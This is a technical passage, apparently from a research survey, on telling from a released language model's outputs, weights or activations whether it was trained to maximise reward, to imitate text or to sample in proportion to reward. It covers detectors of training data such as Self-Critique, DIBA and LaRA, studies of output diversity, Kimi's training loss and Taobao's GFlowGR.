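This rise is also evidence about frequency-reward calibration. The written solutions are correct, so they earn the highest possible reward, and the tilted reference distribution never makes such a response less likely than the reference model does, for any τ. A rise of 0.56 per token makes a 300-token solution e¹⁶⁸ times less likely. The model was therefore very far from the tilted distribution, at least for solutions in someone else's wording.

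A likelihood detector would probably also miss a model that had reached the target. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and τ is small. Training then makes every correct solution five times as likely, which lowers its total loss by log 5, or 1.61. For a 300-token solution, that is about 0.005 per token. Supervised fine-tuning in the experiment produced a gap of 0.16 per token between the two sets of problems, about 30 times as large.

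Dai and colleagues conclude that how well likelihood detectors work depends on how closely the training signal follows the text itself. When they rewarded a model for reconstructing a stored text, reinforcement learning did leave a trace in the model's likelihoods. DPO should be an intermediate case, since its loss contains the probabilities of stored responses.

### Self-Critique

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang et al., 2025) uses entropy instead of likelihood. The entropy of a next-token distribution, −Σ p·log p, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and about 0.06 when one of two tokens has a probability of 99%. After reinforcement learning, models are nearly certain about most tokens, even on problems outside the training data, so low entropy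 alone doesn't identify the training problems.

Their method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can leave its usual solution. It first has the model answer the problem by always choosing the most likely token, and records the entropy at each step. It then shows the model this answer, asks for a different line of reasoning, and records the entropies of the second answer in the same way. If E₁ and E₂ are the two lists of entropies and L₁ and L₂ their lengths, then

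score = cos(E₁, E₂) · min(L₁, L₂)/max(L₁, L₂)

The test pads the shorter list with zeros and then computes the cosine, which is 1 when the two lists differ only in scale. A high score suggests that the model repeated its first solution despite the request, and was therefore probably trained on the problem.

Suppose the first answer has entropies (0, 0.7, 0, 0.1) and the second has (0, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0). The cosine is 0.98 and the length ratio is 4/5, so the score, their product, is 0.78. If the second answer has the same uncertain tokens one place earlier, (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), the score drops to 0.13. An extra word at the start of an answer could therefore lower the score even if the reasoning is the same.

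The method works only if the model's first answer is in its context. When Tao and colleagues asked for an unconventional approach without including that answer, the AUC fell to nearly 0.5. The method needs only the probabilities of the top few tokens, not the model's weights. Using the top three tokens instead of the top 50 lowered the AUC on one set of puzzles from 0.658 to 0.646.

The RL-MIA benchmark, built to test the detection method, adds known problems to reinforcement learning data and holds back similar ones. Its problems come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and two kinds of synthetic logic puzzle. The method was also tested on models trained on human preferences, including some trained with TDPO and RTO, which work at the level of single tokens.

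| Task and model | Training | Self-Critique | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward for right answers | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Reward for right answers | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | PPO | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| | GRPO | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Preferences, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PPO | 0.62 | 0.56 |
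| | DPO | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| | TDPO | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| | RTO | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Each AIME test compares 15 training problems with 15 others, so its AUC has a standard error of about 0.09. The perplexity scores were also computed on the models' own responses rather than on stored texts, so the AUC of 0.45 for DPO doesn't rule out detecting its training pairs from their likelihoods.

Self-Critique gives similar results for very different training methods, so an observer can't use it to determine which one a developer used. Tao and colleagues also don't report testing it on a model fine-tuned to imitate solutions to the same problems. A model that had memorised one solution might repeat it just as persistently.

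Exposure to a problem during pretraining weakens the signal. The AUC was 0.59 on a set of school mathematics problems that is common in pretraining data. It was 0.88 on the tenth of those problems with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth.

### What a reward-proportional model should do

Self-Critique relies on the model having few alternatives to its most likely solution. In the three-answer example, the entropy over answers is 0.90 under the reference model. It falls to 0.70 under the tilted target at τ = 0.5 and to 0.64 as τ approaches zero, because the wrong answer disappears. The collapsed policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of only 0.11. A model that still answers B a third of the time should switch more easily than the collapsed policy when someone shows it A and asks for something else.

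Reward-proportional training should therefore weaken the Self-Critique signal. This prediction is untested, because none of the detector studies includes a model trained with a flow-network or distribution-matching loss. FlowRL and GFlowRL would be obvious models to try, because judges rated their solutions as more varied than GRPO's.

If the reference model can solve a problem in only one way, even a perfectly trained reward-proportional model would look as if it had collapsed onto a single method. A fair test therefore needs problems that the reference model can already solve in several ways.

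The preference results count against the prediction. DPO and PPO with a KL penalty both have the tilted reference distribution as their target. Self-Critique still scored 0.62 at detecting both kinds of preference training, so having that target is not enough to hide the training problems. But Chen and colleagues found that DPO training can end far from its optimum, so these results don't show what would happen to a model that reached the target. The main mathematics and logic runs used no KL loss, so they are evidence about reward maximisation.

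### Convergence across samples

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, compared many solutions to each problem instead of two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and DAPO and grouped its solutions by recurring three-word fragments of reasoning. For most training problems, the solutions fell into two to four groups. About 45% of training problems had at most two groups, compared with 22% of problems outside the training data.

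The detector Min-kNN Distance samples 32 solutions to a problem from the model and computes the edit distance between every pair, adjusted for length. It then takes each solution's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest. A low average suggests that the model trained on the problem. Across eight models, the detector's AUC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.51 for Self-Critique.

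Four of those models used the RL-MIA setup for logic puzzles and the same base models as Tao and colleagues. Self-Critique scored between 0.43 and 0.54 on them, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 in the original study. Its success evidently depends on details of training or testing that differed between the two studies.

Min-kNN Distance depends on how much the wording varies within each solution method, so it may still detect training that leaves a model with several methods. If a model divides its 32 samples equally among four fixed solutions, each sample has seven exact copies, and the score is zero, just as it would be with one solution. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model at the tilted target would keep the variety in wording among its correct solutions. Its score could still fall if the wrong solutions that training removed were more varied than the right ones.

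Zhang, Yue and colleagues also tested OpenR1-Distill-7B, which learned by imitating solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Their detector identified the problems used for this imitation with an AUC of 0.76, higher than its average on the reward-trained models. They suggest the student inherited its teacher's convergence. Imitation could also have caused some of the convergence, but either way the signal doesn't separate reward training from imitation.

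The training and comparison problems for this model came from different sources, and perplexity also did well on them, at 0.70, so some of the 0.76 may reflect differences between the two sets of problems.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) assumes that the observer also has the model from before reinforcement learning. If the developer doesn't name that model, fingerprints might identify it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes fingerprints that compare weights, internal activations or responses to infer which model another one came from.

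The method, DIBA, samples eight responses per problem from each model. It measures the success rate before and after training, and how much the trained model's probabilities for its own responses differ from the earlier model's. A classifier trained on labelled problems combines these measurements. On Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.71 and 0.75 after GRPO, and 0.84 and 0.82 after DAPO.

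One of DIBA's measurements is the average log-ratio of the trained model's responses, which estimates the reverse KL from the reference model. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a small τ, the theory of reward-proportional sampling predicts that this average is −log q, where q is the reference model's success rate. That is 1.61 for a problem the reference model solves 20% of the time and zero for one it always solves.

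The results fit this pattern, although the models weren't trained to sample in proportion to reward. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55 on problems that both versions always solved in the tests, and between 0.77 and 0.94 on problems where the success rate was neither 0% nor 100% for both versions.

DIBA should also detect reward-proportional training, because it measures change rather than collapse. The closest evidence comes from runs with a stronger KL penalty, which makes the target softer. In most cases, the stronger penalty hardly affected detection. The exception was a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. DIBA caught fewer of its training problems at a very low false-alarm rate, but that model had also learned almost nothing.

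Detectors transferred fairly well between model sizes, but a detector trained on GRPO models did much worse on DAPO models, and vice versa. The trace that training leaves therefore depends partly on the algorithm, so it may be possible to build a detector that identifies the training objective. DAPO differs from GRPO in several ways, including its lack of a KL penalty, and these results don't show which difference matters.

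DIBA collects nearly everything needed for a calibration test, but it averages the log-ratios over all the responses to a problem. The test would need a separate log-ratio for each response.

### Looking at internal activations

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, argue that a model's internal activations are more reliable than its output probabilities. Their method starts with a problem and several similar ones, then blanks out key information in each. At every layer of the network, it takes three measurements:

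- how far the activations move when the information disappears, compared with the similar problems;
- whether they move in the same direction as for the similar problems;
- how much they vary when the blanked problem is reworded.

Training problems tended to show larger movements and less variation between rewordings. LaRA compares each measurement with its typical value on problems known to be outside the training data, then averages the differences over all layers.

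Among three released models, LaRA's AUC was 0.63 on Eurus, 0.80 on LIMR and 0.54 on Olmo. Self-Critique's was 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42 on the same tests. Each model was tested on 30 training problems and 30 others, which gives standard errors of about 0.06 to 0.08, so only the LIMR result clearly favours LaRA.

The training and comparison problems may differ in ways that have nothing to do with training, which could also explain the LIMR result. All the comparison problems came from the 2026 AIME, while the training problems came from older collections. Simple likelihood scores also worked better on LIMR than they should after reinforcement learning. Perplexity scored 0.73, and Min-K% scored 0.26, which becomes 0.74 if we reverse its ranking.

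Dai and colleagues avoided this by comparing problems from one source. They measured how well a simple linear model and the language model's own output layer could each predict the tokens of a written solution from the activations. Imitation, in the form of supervised fine-tuning, left a stronger trace on these measures than GRPO did. In the deeper layers, supervised fine-tuning improved the two predictions more on training problems than on held-back ones, by 0.04 and 0.18 per token. After GRPO the differences were only 0.002 and 0.03.

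Neither study gives a prediction for reward-proportional training, and many different patterns of activation could produce the same output frequencies.

### Detection at realistic scale

Most of these experiments repeat a small set of problems many times. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) tested detectors on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained at a more realistic scale, with 2.15 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then 260,000 preference pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The comparison problems came from the same sources as the training problems.

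The best of 12 methods, a variant of Min-K%, barely beat chance, with an average AUC of 0.529 over all three stages. It averaged only 0.58 even after supervised fine-tuning alone, where likelihood detectors should do best.

| Detector | What it needs | AUC in its own study | AUC after reinforcement learning in *WildTrace* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Token probabilities | 0.59–0.76 | 0.50 |
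| Min-kNN Distance | 32 samples per problem | 0.57–0.80 | 0.51 |
| DIBA | Probabilities from both models, a grader and labelled problems | 0.71–0.84 | Not tested |
| LaRA | Weights and problems known to be untrained | 0.54–0.80 | Not tested |

The size of the training set explains much of the failure. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.80 when the team fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 examples, but only 0.50 with 100,000. Subtracting a suitable reference model's score raised the AUC for the larger set to 0.73, so access to an earlier model may matter more as the training set grows.

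*WildTrace* also shows that a poor comparison set can produce a misleadingly high score. A perplexity detector separated coding problems from general questions with an AUC of 0.908, although the model had trained on neither set. This is a reason to discount high scores from studies that take their training and comparison problems from different sources.

### Changes to the weights

Someone with the weights from before and after training can also count how many changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that most weights stay the same, within a tolerance, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

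This difference may come from the source of the training text rather than the reward. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses text from people or other models, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses. When training raises a token's probability, the push on its score is proportional to 1 minus its current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.05 gets a push 19 times as large as one with a probability of 0.95. Text from elsewhere contains more tokens to which the model gives a low probability, so it pushes the model harder whether or not there is a reward.

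Rounding may also partly explain why reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged. Common optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and Tao and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth for reinforcement learning, as did Zhang, Yue and colleagues. If the steps go in random directions, 200 of them move a weight by about 14 millionths. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 120 millionths apart, so rounding would erase such a small change. Rounding is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps and still kept 86% of its weights unchanged.

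The small-subnetworks study also includes DPO, which learns from stored pairs of responses. Sparse changes therefore don't seem to require fresh samples from the model during training, though the stored responses may resemble what the model would have written.

A direct test of why reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged would be to fine-tune a model on its own correct answers, with the same learning rate and number of steps as a reinforcement learning run. If most weights still stayed unchanged, the likely cause would be the source of the text or the size of the steps, and imitation could produce the same pattern. If most weights changed, the way reinforcement learning uses the reward would be the better explanation. Flow-network training on a model's own samples uses both a reward and self-written text, so whichever explanation is right, it should leave most weights unchanged,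 as reward maximisation does.

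## Observations of released models

Researchers studying a released model usually have only its outputs, though they can collect as many as they can pay for. The reward is rarely public. For example, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Moonshot, describes grading general tasks with reward models that follow the company's internal criteria. The reference model for reinforcement learning is normally the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, which developers often don't release. Most studies of released models therefore measure only how varied the outputs are.

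### How varied the outputs are

The best-known measurement comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), which asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. It reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. In 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 open models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers were heavily concentrated on one metaphor, with a long tail of rare ones.

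Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such a distribution by its effective number of options, the exponential of its entropy. This number is 2.5 for the reference model and 1.1 for the collapsed policy in the three-answer example. It was 1.86 for the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor.

Of the 12 topics in the new study, time produced the most similar answers within each model, so it was also a favourable topic for showing concentration.

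Jiang's team also measured similarity with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare texts by meaning. Their baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is typically only about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* used for convergence. Same-prompt pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know how many people would also have written about a river.

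These figures pool outputs from several models, so they don't show how often any single model makes a given choice. The pooled share would be 80% if 12 of 15 models always wrote about a river and three never did, or if every model wrote about a river 80% of the time. In the first case the models would have collapsed completely, while in the second they might be reproducing their reference models exactly.

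The sampling settings distort the frequencies too. Both studies used top-p sampling at 0.9, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, as few as are needed for their probabilities to add up to at least 0.9. If each answer in the three-answer example is one token, this setting removes C from the targets for both τ = 2 and τ = 0.5. Both targets become (0.667, 0.333, 0), so the observer can no longer estimate τ.

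### What narrow and broad outputs say about training

Suppose a reference model used the river in half of its time metaphors, and the released model uses it in 80.5%. The odds have risen from 1 to 4.13, a change of 1.42 in log-odds. At τ = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.14 would produce this change. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference means raters prefer the river to the alternative 53.5% of the time. A slight preference for familiar metaphors among human raters could therefore make a model look collapsed even though it matches its reward-proportional target exactly.

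Imitation could produce the same share, most simply if 80.5% of the example answers mentioned a river. Selecting the examples can also make them less varied. If a company samples four metaphors at a time from a model that uses the river half the time, and keeps one from each set, choosing a river metaphor whenever there is one, 94% of the examples will mention a river. Fine-tuning on them would teach the model that frequency without any reinforcement learning.

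The supervised stage may also copy models that have already had reward training. *Kimi K2.5* describes fine-tuning data built from the answers of two earlier Kimi models and several in-house expert models, with human annotation and several rounds of checking. Any convergence in those models' answers could pass to the new model before its own reinforcement learning begins. OpenR1-Distill-7B, which was trained to imitate a reward-trained model, showed such convergence in the detection experiments.

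Broad output doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models in the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, including reasoning models, which developers usually train with reinforcement learning. They used 36 prompts with no topic, such as "Actually," and left out the chat template, the formatting that normally marks a conversation. The texts covered 123 well-populated subject categories, from cooking to archaeology.

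The most common subjects differed between model families. GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, while Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could explain the GPT-OSS figures, but so could pretraining or fine-tuning on a lot of technical text. Kwon and Zou suspect that training data explains a similar case, Qwen's tendency to write multiple-choice questions. They compare finished models with each other, so their frequencies don't show what any stage of training changed.

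The same model can also look broad or narrow depending on the prompt. When Kwon and Zou restored the chat template, models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a change of prompt reliably made answers more varied. Graders score responses to the developers' training prompts, and a fragment like "Actually," may be very different from any of those prompts.

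A more informative study would sample one model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. This is possible for at least some models, since the WildTrace detection study had access to an Olmo 3 model at several stages. The study would need more than the usual 50 samples, which give a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way at a true share of 80%. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80.5% at two standard errors would require about 460 answers from each stage.

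### Asking for random draws

Some prompts determine the correct frequencies, such as a request for a random whole number from 0 to 100, so the observer doesn't need a human baseline. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-J's answers were already far from uniform before they trained it on any reward. The model had only been through instruction tuning, which usually means supervised fine-tuning, so this is further evidence that a model's outputs can be narrow without reinforcement learning.

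A model may match a reward-proportional target and still fail such a test, because the tilted reference distribution still favours outputs that were likely under the reference model. A pass may result from training on evenly spread examples, from flow-network training or from a reward such as MARA's. The observer also needs the frequencies from before training, as in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2.

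The draws should also come from separate conversations. In a single list of 100 numbers, the model's earlier choices are in its context and it can avoid repeating them, so the list can look uniform even if the first number is always 42. A perfect sampler would still need about 5,000 conversations to bring the KL divergence expected from chance down to 0.01.

### Kimi k1.5: a moving target

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot introduced in 2025, is the closest thing to a well-known language model with a flow-network loss. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, analyse the method, which Moonshot also used for Kimi K2. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training then reduces

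loss(y) = ( log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − ( r(y) − r̄ )/τ )²

Here π_t is the policy at the start of the round and r̄ is the average reward of its responses. This is the trajectory balance loss with the previous policy in place of the original reference model and r̄/τ in place of log Z.

The GFlowRL paper nevertheless lists Kimi's method with PPO and GRPO as reward-maximising, because the tilts accumulate when the reference model is updated. If each round uses the correct Z and reaches its target exactly, the policy's temperature relative to the original model is τ/k after k rounds.

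Take the three-answer example with τ = 0.5, but let B earn 0.9 because it is slightly worse than A:

| Rounds | Temperature relative to the original model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.286 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.937 | 0.063 | almost 0 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | almost 0 |

Each round has a reward-proportional target, but over the whole run the model moves towards the single best answer. Liu and colleagues' label therefore fits the run, even though the loss for one round looks like a flow network's.

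If A and B earn exactly the same reward, noiseless training rounds keep the ratio of their probabilities at 2. Real rounds are noisy and might move the ratio to 3. The loss pulls it back towards 2 if the reference is fixed, but if the reference is renewed each round, the next round's loss favours 3 and the errors accumulate. If each round shifts the natural logarithm of the ratio by 0.1 in a random direction, the typical drift after 100 rounds is 1, a factor of 2.7. Failing a test for preserved ratios would then be weak evidence about the reward.

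Replacing log Z with the average reward also changes the target within a round. The approximation is good for large τ and poor for small τ. On a prompt that the model gets right 20% of the time, with τ = 0.1, τ·log Z is 0.84 but the average reward is only 0.2. The loss on right answers is therefore zero only at a log-ratio of 8, which would make them almost 3,000 times as likely. Their total probability can rise at most fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, so the loss can't reach zero.

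Xu and colleagues derive the policy that comes closest. It exactly optimizes a different objective, which adds a penalty on the χ² divergence to the usual KL penalty. The χ² divergence is the average squared difference between π(y)/π_t(y) and 1. For rewards of 0 and 1, the strength of the χ² penalty remains substantial even as τ approaches zero.

In the 20% case, this optimum gives an accuracy of about 91% after one round, compared with 99.98% under the exact exponential target. The log-ratios of right and wrong answers differ by 3.7 instead of 10. On a prompt the model already gets right 90% of the time, they differ by 9.1. A perfectly trained Kimi-style model would therefore fail a test for a common slope across prompts even after one round, as a FlowRL model would. It would still pass a test for equal log-ratios among equally rewarded answers to the same prompt, because the log-ratio there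 depends only on the reward.

Xu and colleagues report that the method was more stable than GRPO and did better on mathematical reasoning. They attribute the stability to the additional penalty, which makes updates more conservative when the model is rarely right. Moonshot's approximation may therefore be useful for training even though it moves the model away from the reward-proportional target.

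The successor's loss, described in *Kimi K2.5*, is further from one that trains a model to sample in proportion to reward. It multiplies each token's probability ratio by the response's reward minus the group average, then subtracts τ times the square of that token's log-ratio. It also ignores tokens whose ratio has left a set range. Squaring each token's log-ratio separately can give a very different penalty from squaring the whole response's log-ratio. If 1,000 tokens each have a log-ratio of 0.01, the response's log-ratio is 10 and its square is 100, but the separate squares add up to only 0.1. Spreading the same total log-ratio over 500 tokens would double that sum to 0.2. Longer responses can therefore move further from the previous policy for the same penalty, which resembles the length effect in FlowRL.

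Its reward also alternates between two phases. In one, once the model is accurate enough on a problem, a right answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget. In the other, length doesn't matter. After equal numbers of exact rounds in the two phases, a right answer over the budget would have accumulated half as much reward as one within it. This scheme cut output length by 25% to 30% with little loss of accuracy. An observer who tested the finished model against an answer key would be using the wrong reward. Moonshot's later *Kimi K3* (2026) also highlights reinforcement learning, but an observer can't determine from that label alone which target to test.

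### GFlowGR: a flow network in Taobao's advertising

*GFlowGR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained with an explicit flow-network loss. It reports that Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, has used the model across its search advertising since May 2025 to choose which ads shoppers see. The model's tokens are parts of product codes. It reads a user's history and generates a short sequence of tokens, three in the paper's examples, that identifies a product.

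Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the one product a user chose. GFlowGR adds other products to each training example and gives each a reward. In the experiments on public data, the reward is the sum of three numbers: how strongly the user responded, a score from an older recommendation model, and how many code tokens the product shares with the chosen one. The flow-network loss then pushes each product's probability towards R/Z, so the target is directly proportional to reward and doesn't include a reference model.

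However, the full loss also keeps the imitation term. Suppose the chosen product has a reward of 4.8 and an added one has 1.4. The flow target makes the first 3.4 times as likely as the second, while the imitation term is lowest when the model picks the chosen product every time. If these were the only two products, Z could adjust freely and the two terms had equal weight, the combined loss would be lowest at a ratio of 4.2. The published formula also uses a single Z for all users, but rewards add up to different totals for different users, so one Z can't generally be right for everyone.

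In a 15-day test on live traffic, GFlowGR raised revenue by 0.43%, revenue from newly listed products by 4.0%, and the share of products shown by 0.11%. On Taobao's stored data, it placed the right product in the top 20 more often (0.444) than GRPO (0.427) or plain supervised fine-tuning (0.358). These are good commercial results, but they don't measure whether the model samples products in proportion to their reward. A top-20 list depends only on the order of the probabilities, so two models could produce the same list even if one made the first product twice as likely as the second and the other made it a million times as likely.

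Wang and colleagues directly compared the spread of GFlowGR's recommendations only with that of supervised fine-tuning, and only on public data. GFlowGR spread its recommendations slightly more evenly over the catalogue, with a standard deviation 2.2% smaller. That could happen even if each user's recommendations became narrower, as long as different users saw different products. A calibration test would check whether, across the products in one user's training example, the log-probabilities rise with the log-rewards at a slope of 1.

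### Frequencies that match correctness and frequencies that match reward

Researchers often call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If confidence means how often the model repeats an answer, answers it gives 70% of the time should be right 70% of the time. Evaluations of released models usually check this kind of calibration, which can give different results from frequency-reward calibration.

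Suppose a model faces many questions that look alike to it. Each has two possible answers, X and Y, and X is right in 70% of cases. A right answer earns 1, so the average reward is 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y. The model can't tell the questions apart, so it must use the same frequencies for all of them. If the reference model says X 70% of the time, the training aims give:

| Training aim | How often the model says X |
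|---|---|
| Imitation of text with the right answers | 70% |
| Proportional to average reward | 70% |
| Tilted reference, τ = 0.5 | 84% |
| Tilted reference, τ = 0.1 | 99% |
| Reward maximisation | 100% |

With τ = 0.1, the model says X 99% of the time although X is right only 70% of the time. It is badly overconfident, even though its answer frequencies follow the average reward exactly as the target prescribes. The imitation-trained model has never received a reward, but it says X 70% of the time and is perfectly calibrated to correctness. A model that samples literally in proportion to reward also says X 70% of the time, so the usual calibration test can't distinguish it from the imitation-trained model.

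An observer therefore can't conclude that a model missed a reward-proportional target just because reinforcement learning made it overconfident. They would also need to know τ and compare the model's new frequencies with those of the reference model.

Questions with several right answers separate the two kinds of calibration more clearly. In the three-answer example, A and B are both certainly right, so a model that matched frequency to the chance of being correct would have to give each of them 100% of the time, which is impossible. Under the tilted reference distribution, frequency-reward calibration still predicts that A remains twice as common as B.
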